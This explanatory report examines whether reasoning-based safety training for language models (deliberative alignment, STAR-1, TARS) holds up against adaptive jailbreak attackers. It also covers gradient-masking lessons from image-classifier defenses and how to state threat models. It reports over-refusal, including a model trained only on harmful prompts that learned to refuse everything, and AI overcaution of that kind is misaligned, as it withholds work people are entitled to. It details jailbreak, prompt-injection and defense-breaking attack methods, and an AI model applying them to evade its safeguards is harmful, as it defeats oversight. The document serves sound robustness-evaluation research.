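# Testing reasoning-based safety defenses against attackers who know how they work

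## How models are trained to reason about safety, and what is claimed for it

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that build these models write rules about what the models should not help with, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm, and train them to refuse requests that break the rules. Since 2024, some developers have also had the model write out reasoning about whether the rules allow a request before it answers. Any training or prompting that makes a model do this is a reasoning-based safety defense. Developers report that such defenses make models harder to misuse. Separate tests are needed to find out whether this holds against a person who knows about the defense and writes attacks to defeat it.

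A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The text of that reasoning is called its chain of thought, which the developer may show to the user or hide. OpenAI was early to build such models. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the first convincing results to mid-2023.

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task, and the user is usually the victim. Researchers score both with an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds once on each, the rate is 10% by attempts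 and 100% by requests.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defense works and designs or optimizes the attack against it. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and internal states, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs.

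### Deliberative alignment, step by step

The best-known reasoning-based defense is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series of reasoning models. It was a response to two weaknesses in earlier methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and those ratings steer the training. In Constitutional AI, a model does the rating using written principles. Both methods use the rules only to produce the ratings, so the model being trained never sees the text of the rules. It has to infer from many examples which answers are acceptable, and it has to answer immediately, without reasoning through borderline cases. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes both jailbreaks and needless refusals partly to these two weaknesses.

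OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but not trained on any safety data. It takes prompts sorted by safety category and precedes each prompt with the rules for its category. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A second model, called a reward model, is also given the rules and scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

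Then OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts, so each example consists of a request, some reasoning that refers to rules, and an answer. OpenAI trains the model further to reproduce these examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Because the rules are no longer in the prompts, the model can reproduce the reasoning only if it has learned what the rules contain, and it can later recall them when a user writes something relevant.

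The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model responds to prompts, the same reward model is given the rules and scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People don't write or label example chains of thought at any stage, so the method needs far less human labor than earlier ones.

OpenAI illustrates the result with an example in which a user disguised a request for help evading the police and added instructions meant to make the model comply. OpenAI's o1 model, released that month, recovered the request in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the relevant policy and refused.

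The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model could catch most jailbreaks in circulation by reasoning about whether a message looks like one. But in *On Deliberative Alignment*, he also points to a weakness in the training loop. Models both generate and grade the examples, and humans evaluate the results only afterwards, so a mistake in the initial setup can persist in the finished model. Human checks at the end would catch the mistakes that people can recognize, which are roughly the ones older methods already caught.

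### The two benchmarks and the 2024 results

OpenAI's headline chart for o1 plotted results on two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and XSTest. StrongREJECT is an academic test of jailbreak resistance that combines forbidden requests with common jailbreak techniques from the research literature. XSTest measures needless refusal, using harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process. Both tests are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on jailbreak resistance but be useless.

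The StrongREJECT score in that chart is goodness@0.1. For each forbidden request, the tester tries every jailbreak technique on a list, scores the safety of each response, and averages the worst 10% of the scores. The final score is the average across all requests. Suppose the list has 20 techniques, and a model fully refuses a request under 18 of them and fully complies under two. Its ordinary average for that request is 0.9, but its goodness@0.1 is 0. Goodness@0.1 is a much better guide to what a determined user could get, since such a user will keep whichever technique works. But it covers only the techniques on the list, so it doesn't account for any invented after the list was drawn up.

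OpenAI reported that, on these two measures together, o1 beat GPT-4o, its earlier model without a reasoning stage, and two models from rival companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, gives further figures. Each score in it is the share of responses that an automated grader passed.

| Test | What counts as a pass | GPT-4o | o1 |
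|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal set | No unsafe output | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Challenging refusal set | No unsafe output | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Toxic conversations from WildChat, a public chat corpus | No unsafe output | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | Helps with a harmless request | 0.924 | 0.94 |

The large gain is on the challenging set, which OpenAI built because both models were close to perfect on the standard one. The gain on XSTest is small, and o1-preview, an earlier release in the same family, scored 0.976 there, higher than o1. When prompts included images, o1 helped with 96% of harmless requests, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but it scored slightly lower on harmful requests, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

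These numbers are two years old and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. o1 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than deliberative alignment, and it kept the older refusal training and moderation filters, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the improvement came from reasoning about rules.

### Open recipes

Outside researchers have tried to reproduce the method with models anyone can download, which allows controlled comparisons that OpenAI's figures do not. OpenAI's model learns from its own reasoning, but in most open versions, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, a stronger reasoning model reads the policies and writes the examples, and a weaker one learns to imitate them.

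*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a data set for this kind of imitation. The researchers started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates to reach roughly 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight safety categories, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer each instruction using the matching policy. GPT-4o then graded each example on safety, sound reasoning and whether it used only the relevant rules. The researchers kept the 2,368 examples that earned full marks on all three, then cut these to 1,000 while keeping the categories and sources balanced.

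Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on those 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Across five models, the average safety rate on four benchmarks rose by 40 percentage points. The smallest model's rate rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest model's rose from 68.4% to 96.1%. General reasoning ability fell by about one point on average.

The more telling experiment removed the reasoning from the examples and left only requests and answers. Three reasoning models trained this way had safety rates 18.5 points lower on average than with the full examples, so the reasoning text itself improved safety. But the gap shrank with model size, from 36 points for the smallest of the three to 5 for the largest, and ordinary models with no reasoning stage did better with the answer-only examples. These results give little support to the idea that very large models owe most of their safety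 to reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also saw signs on XSTest that models trained on STAR-1 refused requests needlessly. When they added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training data, the average share of XSTest requests that two of the models would help with rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) relies on reinforcement learning instead. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first briefly trained a model to imitate about 3,600 examples from DeepSeek-R1. They stopped early so that the model would still produce varied reasoning for reinforcement learning to select from. The reinforcement learning stage used 2,000 prompts, some harmful, some harmless, and some harmless but suspicious-sounding.

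The reward depends on the type of prompt. For a harmful prompt, an automatic moderation tool scores the answer for harm in each of several categories, from 0 to 1. If the highest score, s, is below 0.1, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 1 − s. For a harmless prompt, the reward is a separate model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the answer does the task. The training program multiplies either reward by a format term, which is 1 if the model opened and closed its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise.

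Kim and colleagues combined harmful and harmless prompts after training on harmful prompts alone had failed. In that earlier training, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests, since refusing everything earned the full reward and required no reasoning. With harmless prompts included, the model kept reasoning, and it wrote more on ambiguous requests than on plainly harmful ones. At a given level of helpfulness, it resisted attacks better than models trained by imitation alone or by reinforcement learning without reasoning. However, the reward depends only on the final answer and the format, not on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

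A newer variant replaces long policies with short safety codes and worked cases. In one example from *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), a model trained this way reasoned its way to a correct refusal even though its training had never included the detailed rules.

### The approach in 2026

OpenAI's rules have changed since o1. They are published in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use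 good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The firm safety boundaries remain, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes an updated chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict, and new guidance on weighing context such as earlier conversations.

How much of this is new is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. Both are still built from rules and principles of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character. Two of the changes he lists bear on attacks. The Spec now discusses at length how to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and it names manipulation by third parties, which would cover prompt injection, as a source of risk. A model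 that weighs intent and context can recognize a disguised harmful request that a literal reading would miss, but it also gives dishonest users more ways to mislead it.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI concedes that they "do not yet fully reflect" it and is testing new training methods to teach the values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The update is therefore poor evidence about how well any current model reasons over its rules. Researchers still often refer to deliberative alignment, but doubts about it also remain common. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models trained for safety can deliberate robustly across varied and adversarial settings.

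### Three claims that often run together

The claim that "reasoning makes the model robust to jailbreaks" can mean that the model refuses known attacks, that it generalizes to attacks unlike those in its training, or that it withstands attackers who have studied the defense. Evidence for each of these meanings is weak evidence for the one listed after it.

The 2024 results are good evidence for the claim about known attacks. In the system card, OpenAI uses the phrase "known jailbreaks". It tested o1 on jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic, publicly known techniques applied to standard requests, jailbreaks by human testers, and StrongREJECT. o1 did better than GPT-4o on all four, most clearly on StrongREJECT, and its XSTest score rules out the explanation that it simply refused more often.

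The evidence that this training generalizes is partial. OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike the training data. STAR-1 also supports this claim, reporting that safety rates rose by an average of 35 points on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Kim and colleagues found that imitation tended to fit the training prompts too closely, while reinforcement learning generalized better. Even a jailbreak that is absent from a model's training data may be an old one, written with an ordinary model in mind. Mowshowitz made this point about o1, noting that the attacks in the tests had essentially been designed against models without deliberative alignment. He expected later attacks to target the chain of thought.

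The original results do not establish that o1 could withstand an attacker who had studied the defense. Two exercises with human testers provide the closest evidence, but their results conflict. In one, experienced testers talked to o1 and GPT-4o side by side without knowing which was which. Among conversations with at least one unsafe response, they judged o1 the safer model in 60% and GPT-4o in 28%. In the other, participants attacked the models in a public arena run by the security company Gray Swan. Their attempts succeeded somewhat more often against o1 than against GPT-4o for harmful text (6% versus about 3.5%) and prompts with images (5% versus 4%), but somewhat less often for malicious code (5% versus 6%).

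OpenAI attributes the worse figures to the length and detail of o1's answers once an attack had got past its refusals, which made more of the answers harmful enough to count as successes. This is plausible, since attacks using text or images succeeded only if an automatic filter gave the output a harm score of 0.8 or more. If so, the arena results are weak evidence of how often o1 failed to refuse. The arena also did little to test attackers who knew how the defense worked. OpenAI published its account of deliberative alignment on December 20, fifteen days after the system card, so participants had at most an outline of the method.

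Kim and colleagues went further in testing TARS. They optimized three of their four attacks directly on the model under test, and they aimed one white-box attack at the start of the reasoning because they knew the defense lay there. That attack disrupted the format of the reasoning in about 31% of responses, but where the format survived, 93% of the final answers were safe, compared with 83% for a model trained by imitation. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers did not attack the answer that follows the reasoning because doing so would have taken too much computing power. They acknowledge that a bigger budget or a better-chosen target would make the attack stronger, though they expect a stronger attack would hurt the comparison models too.

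## Gradient masking: how image-classifier defenses passed tests they should have failed

A low attack success rate can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak. Researchers who defend image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone trained language models to reason about safety rules. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Many of these defenses blocked the usual way of searching for harmful inputs, but the inputs still existed.

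### How attackers search for adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "airplane". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier misclassifies it but a person still sees the original object. In a well-known case reproduced in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a small calculated change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence.

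Researchers fix in advance how much the attacker may change an image. A common rule lets each color value of each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, they would measure it under the strongest attack the rule allows. The attack they run may be weaker, so the measured figure is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

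Attackers rarely find these changes by guessing. A classifier computes a score for each class, and calculus gives the slope of that score with respect to every pixel value. The full set of slopes is the gradient, and it shows which way to nudge each pixel to make "cat" more likely. The standard search method, projected gradient descent, uses a number called the loss, which is high when the classifier's answer is wrong. The attacker's program shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats this up to hundreds of times:

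next image = clip(current image + step size × sign of the gradient)

### Hiding the gradient leaves the weakness in place

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). OpenAI explains it with a classifier that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and now outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the picture. But the classifier still mislabels every picture it mislabeled before.

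The same thing can happen when the input is a single number, x. Say the score is x rounded to one decimal, and the classifier answers "B" if the score is above 0.55 and "A" otherwise. At x = 0.53, the score is 0.5 and the answer is "A". Moving x to 0.54 leaves the score at 0.5, so the slope is zero and a gradient search stays at its starting point. Yet increasing x by 0.03, to 0.56, raises the score to 0.6 and changes the answer to "B".

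To find that move, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the slope. Without rounding, the score is x and its slope is 1, so the search moves x upward. Two steps of 0.015 bring it to 0.56. Guessing would work too, since about one in six random points between 0.50 and 0.56 lies above the threshold.

Attackers who cannot see the gradient can train their own imitation of the defended model and use the imitation's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested this on a classifier trained to resist small changes, of up to 0.15 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1. With changes of 0.4, a direct attack fooled the classifier on 43% of images, while an attack built on the imitation fooled it on 71%. The direct attack had more information and still did worse, so it was evidently getting poor gradients. When the classifier was trained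 with changes of 0.3 instead, both attacks at that size fooled it on only about 1% of images, which suggests that this version had gained some real robustness.

### Three types of obfuscated gradient, and a remedy for each

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by how a defense is built, and describes three types.

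Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical error. The remedy is a differentiable stand-in. The attacker's program runs the real defense on the forward pass, when it computes the output, and swaps in a similar smooth function on the backward pass, when it computes the gradient. Many defenses clean up the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g does nothing:

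gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the search needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. Shattering can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read paper ballots and got gradients of zero from two ordinary models that nobody had tried to defend in this way. The paper traced the zeros to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

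Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. If the true slope is 1 but each draw gives either 4 or −2 with equal chance, a single draw has the wrong sign half the time, but the average of many draws is close to 1.

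Gradients can vanish or explode when a defense runs a long chain of computations, such as repeatedly adjusting an image to remove suspicious details. The gradient through the chain is the product of the slopes of all the steps, so 50 steps that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10^15. The attacker can avoid this problem with a change of variables, writing the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only images the clean-up g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then leave g out of the calculation and search over z with ordinary gradients.

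### The 2018 re-test

Athalye and colleagues applied these remedies to nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They took the accepted papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The re-test broke six of those completely and one partly, and it kept to the limits that each defense's own designers had set. Four of the six show how large the gap could be:

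| Defense | What it does to the image | Robust accuracy, designers' test | Robust accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and borders at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves it toward a more typical image | 46% | 9% |

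The designers of the resizing defense had considered an attack covering many more random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of the choices was enough to break the defense. Defense-GAN, which redraws each image with a generative model before classifying it, was only partly broken. One attack used a change of variables to produce images that would have beaten a perfect version of this defense, but the attack failed because the real version redrew the images imperfectly. A second attack, which used a stand-in gradient, succeeded 45% of the time.

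Both of the defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, in which designers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. In the stronger version, each training step searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this model kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. The robustness was modest, since an ordinary model gets 95% on unaltered images, and it applied mainly to the kind of change used in training.

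Adding a masking defense to adversarial training could make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training scored 80% in its designers' test but 30% in the re-test, worse than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the model never learned to resist a strong attack.

Adversarial training has improved since then, but it still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under a standard suite of attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel could compare 90 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, and their accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending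 on the benchmark.

### Five warning signs

Several of the masked defenses could have aroused suspicion before anyone built a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search is failing:

1. An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still succeeds less than 100% of the time.
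4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
5. Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

Each sign is a comparison whose outcome should be certain. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit on changes to the image can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the better-equipped attacker does worse, something is wrong with the attack. The rounding example shows the fourth sign, because one guess in six succeeds while the gradient search always fails. It also shows the third and fifth, because the search never moves, so loosening or removing the limit doesn't help.

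The designers of thermometer encoding reported results that showed the second sign. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another model. These comparisons don't depend on images, so testers can adapt them to reasoning models, for example by checking that giving an attacker more attempts never lowers its success rate.

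### The 2020 re-test

Designers responded to these findings by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Researchers who re-tested language-model defenses in 2025 found the same pattern.

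The 2020 attacks needed no new techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without refitting it to the new one. The main theme Tramèr and colleagues identify is simplicity, because each added part can introduce errors and a simple attack is easier to fix when it fails. The designers of one adversarial-image detector had tested it with an attack that combined four goals in one formula. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, then blended it with the original in different proportions until the detector let the blend through. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

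Another theme is to attack the whole defense, including any processing of the image before classification. One defense blended each input with random other images and averaged the answers. Its designers ran many separate attacks and averaged the finished results, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, and accuracy dropped to 43.9%, about the same as without the defense. But a complicated defense may have one part that matters far more than the rest, and the attack should then target that part. A classifier built from three networks combined four terms into each class's score, and only one differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%.

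The attacker also has to choose which number the search should raise or lower. One detector added random noise to images and flagged those whose scores shifted unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made their altered images match the scores of an ordinary picture from another class, both with and without noise, and the detector caught none. Improving the chosen number must also always bring the attack closer to success. Another defense had a separate detector for each class, and only the detector for the predicted class could block an image. Its designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the incorrect classes at once. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

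An attack with a well-chosen goal still fails if its search stops too early. One defense was an ensemble of models, and its designers reported 48% accuracy against an attack of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26%. With 50 steps they got 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three repeats 7%. Adding a different search method and repeating it brought accuracy to 0%. The designers had reported a high accuracy because they had not run their attack for long enough, not because the defense hid its gradients.

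The last theme is to use a strong attack for adversarial training, and thermometer encoding had already illustrated why. Another defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, explicitly to destroy the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 50% in its designers' test. It scored 0.16% when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image.

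They pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so surviving old attacks is only a sanity check, even if those attacks were adaptive when they were new. They also concluded that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand, but later evidence has weakened that conclusion. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defenses, and the best agent broke 21% of them unaided. Another agent broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching. Those agents used models from early 2025 or before, so agents using current models would probably do considerably better.

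### Passing the checks does not rule out masking

Signs of gradient masking are easy to misread. One of the thirteen defenses combined the answers of many small classifiers in a way that worked like an error-correcting code. Its designers plotted accuracy against the size of the allowed change and took the steep fall as evidence that there was no masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% when every pixel could move by half of the full scale, which is enough to turn every picture the same flat gray and leave nothing to classify. When Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable step from the calculation and strengthened the search, accuracy at the usual limit dropped from a reported 57% to under 5%.

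A defense can also show none of the five signs and still depend on masking. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but many later designers treated it as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network, had passed all five checks. They trained a standard network with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under an iterative attack, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it, so the noise seemed to help. But when they averaged the attack's gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, which meant the noise had made the network easier to attack.

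Their figures also suggest why the checks missed it. The noise had weakened both attacks, but the iterative attack still did better than the one-step attack, which left 71.2% accuracy, so the first warning sign was absent. Although a warning sign is strong evidence that a test has failed, finding none of the five is therefore only weak evidence that it has worked. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checks, but concede that it might also miss some masking.

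Remedies for gradient masking can also produce weak tests. Some newer defenses purify images with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Researchers often tested these defenses by assuming, on the backward pass, that the purifier left the image unchanged. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared this approximation with computing the gradient through the whole purifier. The full gradient gave the stronger attack, reducing robust accuracy to 33%, 24% and 0% for three purification defenses, well below what the approximation had suggested. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation is poor because a diffusion purifier changes even clean images a good deal. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) likewise attribute much of the apparent robustness of such purifiers to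 inaccurate gradients, and to tests that purified each image only once.

### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defense that needed no adversarial training. It feeds the classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from many layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. An attack that changes the final layer's prediction often leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct, so CrossMax limits the influence of any one overconfident layer. Under AutoAttack, a widely used automatic suite of attacks, the defense scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes. Image changes optimized against the defense also looked meaningful to people. An image pushed toward "cat" acquired cat-like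 features, as tends to happen with models that really are robust.

In November 2024 another group reported that an adaptive attack had cut the robustness to almost nothing, but the attack had a bug. It ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, measured from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, twenty times the allowed limit, as *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents. The group acknowledged the mistake in December.

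*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the corrected re-test, still found severe masking. The original attack code passed only 60% of a test in which the researchers had planted weaknesses for it to find. Using the public version of the defense, they first reproduced scores of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. A plain gradient search with 500 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 54%. Building the attack on a copy that replaced CrossMax with a simple average lowered it to 33%, and also averaging over the randomness lowered it to 28%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11%. The same sequence lowered the CIFAR-100 score to 14%.

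Zhang and colleagues conclude that meaningful-looking gradients are poor evidence of robustness. Robust models often have them, but so did this one and an earlier defense among the thirteen from 2020. To avoid repeating their error, the researchers now save the altered images to disk and have a separate program check them against the original images and the original defense.

Fort accepts that the defense is somewhat vulnerable but disputes how much. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a model larger than the public one. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger model because its code and weights were not available. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. A lecture audience given two altered images and a short list of classes mostly chose the same wrong answers as the model. Two images are weak evidence, but if the point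 holds more widely, some attacks that researchers count as successes at 8/255 are not mistakes by the classifier.

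## Stating the claim and what the attacker knows

Fort and the researchers who re-tested his ensemble defense disagreed about a lot, but both sides accepted that one of the attacks broke the rule that no pixel could change by more than 8/255. They could agree on this because the rule was explicit. Claims about reasoning-based defenses often come without any such rule. If a developer says only that its model "resists jailbreaks", nobody can tell which attacks would disprove the claim.

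The claim "resists jailbreaks" lacks a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. This claim has both faults. The developer can dismiss any successful attack as outside the claim's scope, and a critic with access to the weights can retrain the model to comply with every request and call the claim false.

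### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities, the last of which covers both access and resources.

The goal determines what counts as a success. In malware detection, a defender may care only about harmful programs that pass as harmless. A language model developer must similarly decide, for example, whether an attack succeeds whenever the model breaks the rules or only when its answer is complete enough to be of practical use. Jailbreaks and prompt injections also need separate claims, because the attacker wants forbidden text from a jailbreak and control over someone else's task from a prompt injection.

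An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access to several degrees of black-box access. A black-box attacker may see the model's probabilities or only its final output, and may or may not have the training data.

An attacker's capabilities are harder to define for text than for images. Researchers can limit how much each pixel changes because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a jailbreak doesn't have to look anything like the plain request it replaces. Malware is a better comparison, because the attacker may change the program in any way that preserves its harmful behavior. For a language model, the useful limits are how many messages the attacker can send, whether they can include images, which settings they control, and whether they can edit earlier parts of the conversation.

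Once the limits are fixed, robustness has an exact definition. For an image x with correct label y, a classifier f and its loss L, the two usual measures are:

average-case loss = average over all (x, y) of L(f(x), y)

worst-case loss = average over all (x, y) of [the largest L(f(x′), y) for any x′ with D(x, x′) < ε]

D measures how different two images are, and ε is the limit on that difference. For jailbreaks, let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and let s(a, q) be 1 if attack a gets the model to fulfill harmful request q and 0 if it doesn't:

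average-case success = average over requests q of [the average of s(a, q) over all a in A]

worst-case success = average over requests q of [the largest s(a, q) for any a in A]

Suppose A contains 1,000 attacks and exactly one of them works on each request. The average-case success rate is then 0.1%, and the worst-case rate is 100%. A claim without a threat model cannot be tested, because the worst-case rate has no definite value unless A is specified.

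Testers can estimate an average from a few hundred random samples, but random sampling is a poor way to find a worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker searching for one may find it quickly.

Critics have to keep to the threat model too. If a developer claims robustness only to text attacks, a successful image attack is useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

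### Which secrets a defense may keep

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published the principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Security engineers still follow this principle, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access.

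A defense can still hold back a small amount of information, as encryption does with its keys, if the secret meets two conditions:

1. It is easy to replace. If the secret leaks, the defender has an efficient way to generate a new one.
2. An attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

A defense that draws new random numbers for every input meets both conditions, provided we assume the attacker knows how it draws them. Adding the same secret numbers to every output does not meet both, because an attacker can find the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

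### What providers show in 2026

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can read all the text it generates, including its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an example, as a user noted in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. Most people use larger models through a company's interface, and companies differ in whether they show the reasoning. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 models, and its interface also returns the chain of thought with the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

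OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the raw chain of thought. OpenAI returns a summary on request, but may first require the customer's organization to complete verification. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning of any current Claude model, including Fable 5.2. A separate model writes the summaries, and newer models leave them out by default. Several models may also refuse a request to put their reasoning in the answer. Google returns summaries on request for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series.

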